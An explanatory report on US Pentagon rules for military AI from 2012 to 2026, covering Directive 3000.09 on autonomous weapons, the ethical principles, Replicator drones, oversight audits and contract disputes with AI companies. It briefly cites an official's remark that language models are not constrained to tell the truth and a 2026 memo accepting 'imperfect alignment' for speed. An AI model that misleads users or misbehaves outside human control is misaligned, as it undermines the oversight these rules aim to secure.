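# Pentagon officials' view of commercial AI and responsible use rules

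## The Pentagon's AI rules and the offices behind them, 2012 to early 2023

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) has had written rules on autonomous weapons since 2012 and on military AI in general since 2020. It increasingly buys its AI from commercial technology companies. Do Pentagon officials think these companies strengthen the rules or make them harder to uphold?

The oldest of the rules is Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023, and a presidential order of June 2026 requires another update. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Its Responsible AI programme puts those principles into practice when staff design, buy, test and use AI. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys technology from commercial companies, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office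 (CDAO) leads the adoption of AI and oversees Responsible AI. The Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War, so that name appears on some recent documents.

### Why the Pentagon went to Silicon Valley

Ash Carter had a hand in both the weapons rules and the turn to industry. He signed the first Directive 3000.09 as deputy secretary of defense and, as secretary, announced DIU in a lecture at Stanford University in April 2015. The Department of Defense's *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation* reports his argument that technologies the Pentagon had used to target cruise missiles and jam air defences were now on sale to the highest bidder, and that it should respond by partnering with the leading companies. *Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter unveils cyber strategy*, an account by CISAC, the Stanford centre that hosted him, quotes him calling partnership "the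 only way we can do this right". In a speech a year later, reproduced in the Belfer Center's *What's Next for DoD's First Start-Up*, Carter said he had been the first defense secretary to visit Silicon Valley in almost 20 years.

Since 2016, DIU has invited companies to compete with proposals and paid the winners to build prototypes under "other transaction agreements". These are generally exempt from federal procurement regulations and the accompanying oversight, according to *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The exemption exists partly to attract firms put off by slow awards and special government accounting. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move to production without a second competition. DIU made 450 prototype awards from fiscal year 2016 to 2023, and reported that 51 percent of completed prototypes went into production.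 The Department of War's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2021), a page for prospective suppliers, advertises awards in as few as 60 to 90 days, but Edwards (2024), in *Defense Innovation Unit Transitioned 10 Commercial Prototypes to DOD Users*, gives an average of 197 days for fiscal year 2023.

The Pentagon turned to industry for AI through Project Maven. Robert Work, then deputy secretary, set it up by memo in April 2017 to build AI that could sort the drone video overwhelming human analysts, according to Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017). The first software looked for 38 classes of objects, chiefly for the fight against the Islamic State, according to the Department of Defense. The team began with six people, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that its tools were soon in use against the group, whereas most defence programmes take years or decades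 to reach a battlefield. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the project, said in OTH Journal's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan Part 1* (2018) that the solutions came from industry: "This is industry we are talking about; not the Department of Defense."

Google was part of that industry, and its employees learned of the company's role within a year, as C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* recounts. In 2018, some 4,000 of them signed a petition calling on Google to stop. The company announced it would not renew the contract and promised never to develop AI for weapons or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, traces the ethical principles directly to that protest. In this account, the Pentagon's leaders knew they depended on Silicon Valley's talent,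 feared more such resistance, and commissioned a study of AI ethics to show good faith.

### The five ethical principles

The Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee of technology leaders and academics, conducted the study. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*. The board's *AI Principles* gave other reasons for the study, including rivalry with China and Russia and the wish to settle norms before any incident occurred. The dates still support Klare's account, since a 15-month study that ended in October 2019 must have begun in the summer of 2018. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) also supports it, describing the guidance as partly an effort to reassure potential partners in Silicon Valley.

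The Board held two public listening sessions and three expert roundtables, whose participants included AI researchers, retired generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. It also tested the draft in a classified session and a tabletop exercise. The Board had no power to impose its principles. Mark Esper, Mattis's successor as defense secretary, adopted the five principles with changes in February 2020, for both combat and non-combat uses. The table compares the adopted text, from the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, with the Board's draft.

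| Principle | What it requires | What the Pentagon changed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | The Board had also made people responsible for "outcomes" |
| Equitable | The Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | The Board wrote "avoid", and referred to harm to persons |
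| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology and how its makers built it, and can audit methods, data sources and documentation | The Board wrote "technical experts" |
| Reliable | The AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and developers test its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life | The Board wrote "robustness" where the Pentagon put "effectiveness" |
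| Governable | The AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and operators can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves | The Board specified "human or automated" shutdown and named "escalatory" behaviour |

To be reliable, a video-sorting tool like Maven's needs a stated list of the objects and conditions it is meant to handle, and tests in those conditions. It is traceable if analysts and auditors can find out what data went into it. It is equitable if its developers have looked for skewed errors, such as mistaking one group's vehicles or dress for a threat. Someone must be able to take the tool out of service when it goes wrong, and a named official remains responsible for its use throughout.

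The Pentagon made the Board's principles firmer by changing "should" to "will", but it also loosened them by dropping responsibility for outcomes. According to Klare, some Board members had thought an earlier wording of the last principle left too much to chance, and the Board added the phrase about human or automated shutdown to address their concern. The Pentagon's change to that principle undid the compromise. Neither version rules out any use of AI. The Board wrote that it had not designed the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities".

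### From principles to procedure

In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary, set out how the Pentagon would apply the principles. Her memorandum, published by the Department of Defense (2021), rests on six "foundational tenets":

- governance: clear guidelines and lines of accountability at every level;
- warfighter trust: training, testing and real-time monitoring, so that troops have grounds to rely on a system;
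- product and acquisition lifecycle: tools and policies that carry the principles through a purchase from start to finish;
- requirements validation: Responsible AI written into the specifications for new systems;
- ecosystem: cooperation with industry, universities and allies;
- workforce: recruiting and training people who can do all this.

Hicks assigned coordination to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's central AI office since 2018, and to a working council from across the department. The council had 120 days to recommend how to bring Responsible AI into acquisition and 150 days, until late October 2021, to finish an implementation plan.

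DIU moved sooner, and began working the principles into its commercial prototypes in March 2020. In November 2021 it published its Responsible AI Guidelines, which consist of worksheets for planning, developing and deploying a system. Jared Dunnmon, the technical director of DIU's AI portfolio, called them "a step-by-step framework for AI companies" as well as for officials and programme managers (Vergun, *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*). A DIU spokesperson told VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2021) that, unlike most ethics guidelines, they were "highly prescriptive and rooted in action".

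Eleven companies tried the guidelines in 2022, and their experience is the best early evidence of how commercial suppliers fared under the rules. In its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, the Defense Innovation Unit reported that companies with a solid grasp of Responsible AI also tended to perform better overall, and it proposed treating an ethics plan as a sign of technical competence when choosing between bidders. The unit wrote the guidelines itself, and it based this observation on a small group and gave no figures. The conclusion is still notable coming from a buyer, because it makes care about the rules a selling point.

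The same officials also struggled to get information from companies. One company hesitated to explain how it checked for bias, for fear of exposing its algorithm, until DIU promised confidentiality and accepted a description of the metrics instead. Several gave answers too short to assess. Most of the companies that reached deployment were slow or reluctant to share how they ran and updated their models. The weakest point, though, was the government's own monitoring. In many cases the Pentagon lacked the people or tools to monitor a supplier's system after deployment and relied on the supplier to do it, and the Pentagon's own customers for the technology rarely budgeted for monitoring. To DIU's knowledge, nobody in the defence establishment had yet audited a deployed AI system.

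The council's plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, came out in June 2022, about eight months late. It lists 64 lines of effort and assigns an office to carry out each one. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with the new CDAO, whose chief reported directly to the deputy secretary. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of October 2026, under this arrangement the CDAO writes guidance and policy, while the military services and defence agencies do the work and find the staff and money for it.

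These documents differ considerably in how binding they are. The Board's draft was advice. The principles are the secretary's policy for Pentagon personnel, and Hicks's memorandum gave named offices orders with deadlines. The pathway assigns tasks but leaves the services to provide the resources. DIU described its own guidelines as recommendations, far from "highly prescriptive", and some companies were so confused about their status that they consulted lawyers. A company has to follow the guidelines only when its agreement with DIU requires it. Because these agreements sit outside most procurement regulations, much depends on the terms of each one. After the first year, DIU advised including Responsible AI in the statement of work from the beginning, with a price and a timetable.

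### What the 2023 weapons directive requires

Directive 3000.09 has more force than any of these. It binds every organisation in the Pentagon, however a weapon is bought, and treats a prototype in operational use as fielded, so DIU's faster contracts do not bypass it. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers weapons from design to use. It does not cover cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapons, so software that only sorts video is subject only to the ethical principles.

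The categories depend on whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This category includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which allow a person to step in and stop an engagement.

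Designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define the phrase, so its meaning comes from the directive's other requirements. The weapon must finish an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or request more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. A commander can therefore exercise judgment in advance by setting the limits within which the weapon operates. A person does not have to approve every target, since the directive permits weapons that choose their own.

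Developers must then check the hardware and software, test the weapon in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must also show that they can quickly reprogram it on new data. Later changes require further tests, and the service that owns the weapon must provide for monitoring to detect changes in its design or surroundings. DIU had just found that many commercial AI projects lacked such monitoring. The standard is an acceptable level of risk, and according to the glossary, minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

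Most autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the first. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. In the first review, the officials verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second, they look for demonstrated results, trained operators and a monitoring regime. For weapons with AI, both reviews include the ethical principles and the 2022 pathway, which gives those documents a force over weapons that they lack elsewhere.

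Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, if they fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

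The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and it may be broad. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it, and that enemy tanks count as equipment but usually have crews inside. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need".

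A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises programme offices on whether they need a review and prepares the case for consideration by the senior officials, who still make the decision. Its members must be government employees or serving military personnel, so companies are not represented.

Michael Horowitz, whose office received the requests for review, played down the revision. He told reporters in January 2023 that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*. He added that the directive does not cover early research and experiments. Hicks made a larger claim for it in the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, where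 she said the update would help keep the United States the global leader in safety as well as in new systems. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it "not a policy of self-restraint", which is close to Horowitz's own description.

It was unclear how often the Pentagon had used the procedure. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Asked again in early 2023, officials told campaigners that they could not comment on specific weapons.

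### A commercial drone under the directive

The directive does not cover a small, unarmed commercial drone whose software recognises military vehicles. If the Army fits the drone with an explosive charge, it becomes a weapon system, and its category depends on how the Army intends to use it.

In the first version, the software marks three tanks on the operator's screen and ranks them. The operator picks one, and the drone tracks it and flies into it. Because a person selected the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. It still needs testing, a legal review and consistency with the ethical principles, and officials should document why they think it is exempt from senior review. The operator could also choose a particular formation of tanks and let the drone strike within it, because a discrete formation counts as a "specific target group" under the directive. An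 instruction to hit any tank of a certain model would not qualify, because a type of target is not a specific group.

In the second version, the operator sends the drone to search an area and attack any tanks of that model it finds. The software selects the target, so the weapon is autonomous. No exemption applies, because the drone uses lethal force and is attacking rather than defending a base, a crew or another vehicle. The senior officials must approve it before the Army begins formal development and again before the Army fields it, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver. A button that lets the operator call off the strike would make the drone operator-supervised, but it would still need the review.

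| | Operator chooses each target | Software chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Testing and legal review | Yes | Yes |
| Senior review | No | Yes, before formal development and before fielding |

The two drones may have the same airframe, camera and recognition model, and the company might turn one into the other with a software update. The directive partly covers this. A weapon with both modes needs the review, and commanders may not modify an exempt weapon to work outside its exemption without approval. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets change so much that it no longer fits what the officials approved. If a supplier improves its product every few weeks, somebody has to judge whether each release requires a new review.

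## Replicator and the case that speed and responsibility go together, 2023 to 2024

As deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks argued throughout 2023 and 2024 that the Pentagon could adopt AI both quickly and responsibly, and that responsibility would help with speed. She looked to private companies for speed, and admitted in January 2024 that "too often we can struggle just to keep pace" with them, according to Nextgov's *More tech sector collaboration is key to U.S. global leadership* (2024). She believed the rules made troops willing to use what the companies built. In *Remarks of Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen H. Hicks* (2024), she told a forum that "AI will only be used and effective where it is trusted and trustworthy". When she launched an AI adoption strategy in November 2023, she said that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", as quoted in the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases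 AI Adoption Strategy* (2023). In February 2024 she told technology and defence executives that "it has to be both" speed and safety, according to Inside Defense.

Hicks said at the strategy launch that while commercial companies pushed the frontiers of AI forward, the Pentagon was keeping up "with foresight, responsibility and a deep understanding" of the implications. In the October 2024 speech she said that leading tech companies now used the Pentagon's own guidelines and toolkits, so she saw good practice flowing from the government to industry. She named no companies and gave no figures for trust or adoption.

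Doug Beck, the director of DIU and a former Apple executive, gave industry more credit. In the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024), he said the Pentagon could "adopt commercial best practices to iteratively develop, test, and ultimately field autonomous systems". Both the ethical principles and the weapons directive require testing, so on Beck's view companies could supply some of the discipline the rules require. He was describing engineering, though, and did not mention ethics.

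Craig Martell, who headed the CDAO, had also come from industry, where he led machine learning at Lyft and Dropbox, but he was much more wary of what industry was selling. Asked about generative AI at a conference in May 2023, he said he was "scared to death", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer ‘scared to death’ of potential for AI* (2023). He worried that adversaries might use it for disinformation, and that the Pentagon's own people might believe its fluent mistakes "without the providers of the service building in the right safeguards". He called on companies to build tools for checking what the models produce. Other officials were keener. Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who headed the Pentagon's information technology agency, opened his speech at the same conference with an AI clone of his voice and told reporters he was "not scared of generative AI".

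Martell did not want to ban commercial language models, though he said in an Associated Press interview that Newsday carried later in 2023 that they were "definitely not constrained to tell the truth". He said a new group, Task Force Lima, was studying more than 160 possible uses to find the safe ones, such as writing first drafts of text or computer code, which a person would check anyway.

Martell (2024) also came closer than Hicks to admitting that speed has drawbacks. In *Statement for the Record*, he told a House subcommittee of an "inherent tension" between being ready to "fight tonight" and wanting to "get it done right". He mainly meant the choice between quick fixes for commanders and shared systems that last, not a conflict between speed and ethics. But he described the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, which built on DIU's 2021 guidelines, as voluntary. He expected the toolkit to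 give troops "justified confidence" in AI, meaning measurable grounds for relying on it, and so to increase its use. Hicks made the same argument, which works only if programme offices choose to do the checks.

### How Replicator worked

On 28 August 2023, Hicks announced Replicator, a Pentagon plan to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. Bertuca (2023) reports in *DOD reveals new initiative to rapidly mass-produce autonomous weapon systems* that she wanted an arsenal that was "small, smart, cheap and many" to offset China's advantage in numbers. She also wanted a buying process that the Pentagon could reuse for other technologies.

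In September 2023 Hicks promised that Replicator would not create new bureaucracy and that the Pentagon would not request new money for it in fiscal 2024, as the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) reports. The Pentagon first asked Congress for permission to move $300 million from other programmes. It then secured $200 million in the 2024 budget and requested $500 million for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

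DIU was assigned to lead the effort but did not run all of it. Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-in-command, described how the work was divided in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). The armed services led the purchases, the combatant commands worked out how to use the systems, and the research and engineering office handled the testing strategy. DIU helped the services bring in commercial technology and put much of its effort into software. Some of the money went to products ready for mass production and some to riskier new ones, partly to give new firms a chance.

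A steering group of Hicks, Beck and Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led Replicator, according to The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense*. Grady also had a say in senior reviews of autonomous weapons, and Hicks could waive those reviews in urgent cases, so two of the three people responsible for meeting Replicator's deadline had power over the main check on such weapons. This may have helped them settle problems early, but it made the check less independent.

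By November 2024 the Pentagon had considered more than 500 firms and given contracts to more than 30, three-quarters of them companies from outside the traditional defence industry. It kept some systems secret, including long-range strike weapons and uncrewed vessels. These are the main ones known to the public:

| System | Company | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | Loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air and then dives into a target |
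| Altius-600 | Anduril | Loitering munition for the Marine Corps |
| Ghost-X | Anduril | Reconnaissance and finding targets for Army companies |
| C-100 | Performance Drone Works | The same role as Ghost-X |
| Dive-LD | Anduril | Undersea vehicle (press reports only) |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Anduril, Integrated Solutions for Systems, Leidos Dynetics and Zone 5 | Air Force prototypes meant to make long-range strike cheaper |

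The Pentagon also chose seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for command and control. It wanted programs that could coordinate hundreds or thousands of uncrewed machines and keep them working under jamming.

### Who controls the weapons

Under Directive 3000.09, Replicator's unarmed reconnaissance drones need no senior review, but its loitering munitions do if their software selects the targets. The software that coordinates the drones makes it harder to judge which ones need review, because it could change what a drone does after the Pentagon has bought it. One official said the second round of Replicator would focus on software that lets systems work together "to create lethal effects and respond to a very dynamic environment".

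In September 2023, Hicks said the existing policy was enough. "There is always a human responsible for the use of force," she said. She did not say which Replicator systems would need senior review. When the Pentagon announced its second group of systems in November 2024, officials described what each one was for and did not mention the directive. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed whether Replicator was consistent with the directive and the ethical principles as an open issue for Congress.

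Three months after the launch, Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, that the programme's funding was uncertain and its details vague, and that it would force hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to put on weapons. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told him that the Pentagon was still "struggling to adopt" the previous generation of machine learning. Scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials largely agreed that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Experts also expected faster data processing and communication between machines to reduce people to supervisors, especially in drone swarms. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether any such weapon was under formal review.

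Hicks had already answered doubts about money by saying that "not all problems need new money". Martell addressed the other doubts in his own Associated Press interview. He said that whether AI could tell friend from foe should be settled by testing for each use, with a level of precision set in advance. When the interviewer suggested that humans would end up only able to abort missions, Martell said that he trusted his car's adaptive cruise control but did not use its lane-keeping, which he called "terrible". He thought troops should likewise learn when a system works and when it might not.

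That answer is sensible about reliability but doesn't address who decides. Hicks's assurance doesn't settle that question either, because a human can be responsible for a strike without having chosen the target, and the directive allows this. The experts who predicted that humans would become supervisors and the officials who promised human responsibility could therefore both be right.

T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the first phase of Replicator at DIU, said at the Brookings event in August 2025 that he expected cheap chips, within about two years, to let small drones pick out a tank's tracks and hit them almost every time. Commanders would still exercise judgment under Pentagon policy, but mostly in deciding whether to send the drone. He thought this decision would matter more as machines took over the rest, because current AI performs badly in situations unlike its training data,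 which are common in war.

### Hundreds instead of thousands

In 2024 Hicks said Replicator was "on track" to field multiple thousands of systems by the end of August 2025, according to Air University's *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says*. It fielded hundreds, a figure the Congressional Research Service takes from remarks by one former official, Allen, at the Brookings event. Allen said his team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left, a couple of months earlier, and had "thousands more on contract". His count therefore ends before the deadline. But DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports similar accounts from several current and former officials. The Pentagon offered no higher number, and the exact figure is classified.

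The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed software failures, unreliable hardware, manufacturing delays and trouble getting different companies' drones to work together, according to a summary by WJBC. Officials who spoke to The Washington Times (2025) also blamed turf wars inside the Pentagon, and said some established contractors thought DIU favoured Silicon Valley start-ups. Kumar said she had concentrated on hardware at first but found that software was the real challenge. According to Allen, the team spent about six months just gathering the Pentagon's scattered data into a few places where developers could use it.

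Nobody in these accounts blamed the weapons directive or the ethical principles, so the rules do not seem to have held Replicator back. This supports Hicks only weakly, because the Pentagon has not disclosed whether any Replicator weapon went through senior review. If none did, the review could not have caused a delay.

Beck resigned as DIU's director in August 2025. That autumn the Pentagon said it had moved the whole Replicator portfolio from DIU to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within US Special Operations Command, under Lieutenant General Francis Donovan. A separate task force took over the anti-drone work that Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, had added as Replicator's second phase in 2024. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in December that the new group was working on larger one-way attack drones, as reported in Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’*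 (2025).

Beck and other former DIU leaders told The Washington Times that Pete Hegseth, the current defense secretary, was adopting Replicator's approach to buying, but on a larger scale. The Pentagon denied that Replicator was a template for its reforms and called it one of many cases of bypassing the normal system.

### The Political Declaration

While Hicks was promoting these rules at home, the United States was asking other countries to adopt similar ones. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague on 16 February 2023. By November, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, and Hicks put the number at almost 60 in October 2024. China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not joined when Bajak wrote in November 2023. The declaration has no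 legal force. Its November 2023 text contains ten measures, under which states should:

1. adopt principles for responsible military AI and put them into practice;
2. take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI within international law;
3. have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons;
4. act to minimise unintended bias;
5. ensure that personnel take appropriate care when they develop, deploy and use AI;
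6. ensure that their defence personnel can understand and audit the methods, data sources, design and documentation;
7. train the people who use or approve AI, so that they know its limits and do not defer to it automatically;
8. give each system explicit, well-defined uses;
9. test safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's life, and check that systems which keep learning or updating have not lost critical safety features;
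10. build in safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch a system off.

Much of this restates the Pentagon's ethical principles. The third measure is broader than the senior review in Directive 3000.09 because it also covers high-consequence AI other than weapons, but it calls only for oversight, not approval.

The declaration's ten measures are for states to carry out, and they would bind commercial suppliers only through their contracts. A government that buys a model from a company cannot audit the data sources unless the company discloses them, and it cannot check each update for lost safety features unless it learns of the update and has access to test it. DIU had trouble getting this information and access from companies in 2022. A state that took the sixth and ninth measures seriously would have to write them into its purchase contracts, and the declaration leaves each state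 to decide how.

### The inspector general's evaluation

Hicks's argument depends on rules that people in the Pentagon can understand and follow. The Department of Defense Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined part of this in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024), published on 14 November, about two weeks after her speech on trusted AI. The inspectors read policies, drafts and correspondence and interviewed officials from four Pentagon offices. They had also planned to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI, and the full title still refers to acquisition, but they dropped that half when they saw how much policy work was unfinished. They did not test any AI system or examine any supplier.

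The inspectors found that the CDAO still lacked a charter. Hicks had ordered one by 1 June 2022, but it was still a draft in June 2024, two years late and the same amount of time she had allowed for the whole of Replicator. The instruction meant to set AI policy across the Pentagon and the plan for carrying out the 2023 adoption strategy were also still drafts. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organisations that had merged into the CDAO in 2022, and the new drafts would cancel or absorb only six of those documents. The CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about who was responsible for it. Officials blamed a shortage of staff and the amount of coordination required. One official told the inspectors that with a charter "everyone will understand the rules of the road".

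This is awkward for Hicks, who had argued that good rules need not slow AI down, because the CDAO's rules were late while the office kept delivering software and supporting Replicator. The inspectors concluded that the Pentagon "may not be effectively implementing or achieving the full benefits of AI". They did not report that any system was unsafe or broke the ethical principles. They also did not examine Directive 3000.09, which was complete and in force, so their criticism applies more to the general management of AI than to weapons.

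The CDAO disputed part of the finding. John Turner, its acting deputy chief for policy, wrote that the office had already circulated guidance on carrying out the strategy, was following it, and did not need to have it formally signed. He blamed the Pentagon's "organizationally siloed structure" for uneven adoption, but accepted that the inspectors had made "a credible claim" about the missing benefits. The inspectors declined to adopt his explanation because they had gathered no evidence for it. They closed their recommendation on the plan once the CDAO gave them the finished guidance, and kept the other open until the office published its charter and the AI instruction.

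## Officials reject company limits on military use, 2025 to mid-2026

In 2022 and 2023, Pentagon officials worried that commercial AI fell short of their rules. By early 2026, their successors were complaining that a company was holding them to stricter rules than the Pentagon's own.

Commercial suppliers can create two kinds of strain for the Pentagon. The first comes from speed, when a company changes its product faster than the Pentagon can test, document and monitor it. For example, a drone maker might rewrite its targeting software every week and leave no time for tests. More testers would ease this strain. The second comes from company limits, when a supplier forbids a use that the law and the Pentagon's rules allow. The drone maker's contract might ban autonomous attacks even by a weapon that has passed senior review. A dispute over such limits ends only when one side gives way or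 the Pentagon buys elsewhere.

### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the CDAO hired the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for "key national security missions", under contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle 2026) describes more than 400 pages of heavily redacted records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

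The contracts also scheduled the companies for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", on the grounds that they could help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise", according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called that claim dubious. Still, the Pentagon was paying these companies in 2025 to judge the risks of their own models, and months later it refused to let one of them set a limit based on such a judgment.

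In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive. The move put Michael in charge of both adopting AI and overseeing Responsible AI. As under secretary, he already had a vote in the first senior review of autonomous weapons, and he also negotiated with the companies. In February 2026 he said the Pentagon had signed the four contracts "without a lot of specificity", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’*.

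### Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026

In his AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and told his staff that "speed wins". He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and that they had to accept this. He did not define alignment. AI researchers generally use the word for getting a model to do what people intend, and if Hegseth meant that, he was accepting some misbehaviour in exchange for speed. Kathleen Hicks had argued that the Pentagon did not need to make that trade-off.

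Several of his orders bear on responsible use:

| Order | Who carries it out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | 180 days (8 July 2026) |
| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion in purchases | CDAO | 90 days (9 April 2026) |
| Hold a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements | Under secretary for research and engineering | None given |
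| Arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release | CDAO | None given |
| Bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo | CDAO | None given |

The first two orders come from a section on Responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hicks's 2021 memorandum had treated Responsible AI mainly as a set of duties for the Pentagon's own staff. Hegseth used the term for two requirements that restrict only suppliers. The models the Pentagon buys must be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and free of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications".

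He neither repealed nor mentioned the ethical principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticised the omission. Michael said a month later that the principles still applied and that when a secretary's directives lay out policies, "people follow them."

A usage policy is a company's list of what customers may not do with its model. The "any lawful use" clause lets the Pentagon use the model for anything the law permits, even if the policy prohibits it. The clause frees Pentagon staff from company restrictions that the Pentagon can't change by itself, but not from Directive 3000.09 or the ethical principles. In 2022 DIU had advised officials to write Responsible AI into contracts so that suppliers would follow the Pentagon's rules, but Hegseth used contracts to stop suppliers from imposing their own.

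The effect of the objectivity benchmarks depends on how the CDAO writes them. To follow the "equitable" principle, a developer might adjust a model whose answers are skewed. A badly written benchmark could count that adjustment as ideological tuning.

The board could have a larger effect because the ethical principles and the weapons directive are policy, not statute, so on a plain reading its power could extend to them. Hegseth listed testing, certification and security approvals among the areas where he wanted to eliminate "blockers". However, the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive senior review, and only in urgent cases. Hegseth did not explain how the two powers fit together. The memo that criticized company limits also set a 30-day target for new models, which gives testers less time than before and adds to the strain from rapid deployment.

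### The dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. For a time it was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). The military also used it with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to sift intelligence and suggest hundreds of targets in the war in Iran. Anthropic's limits evidently allowed a great deal of military work.

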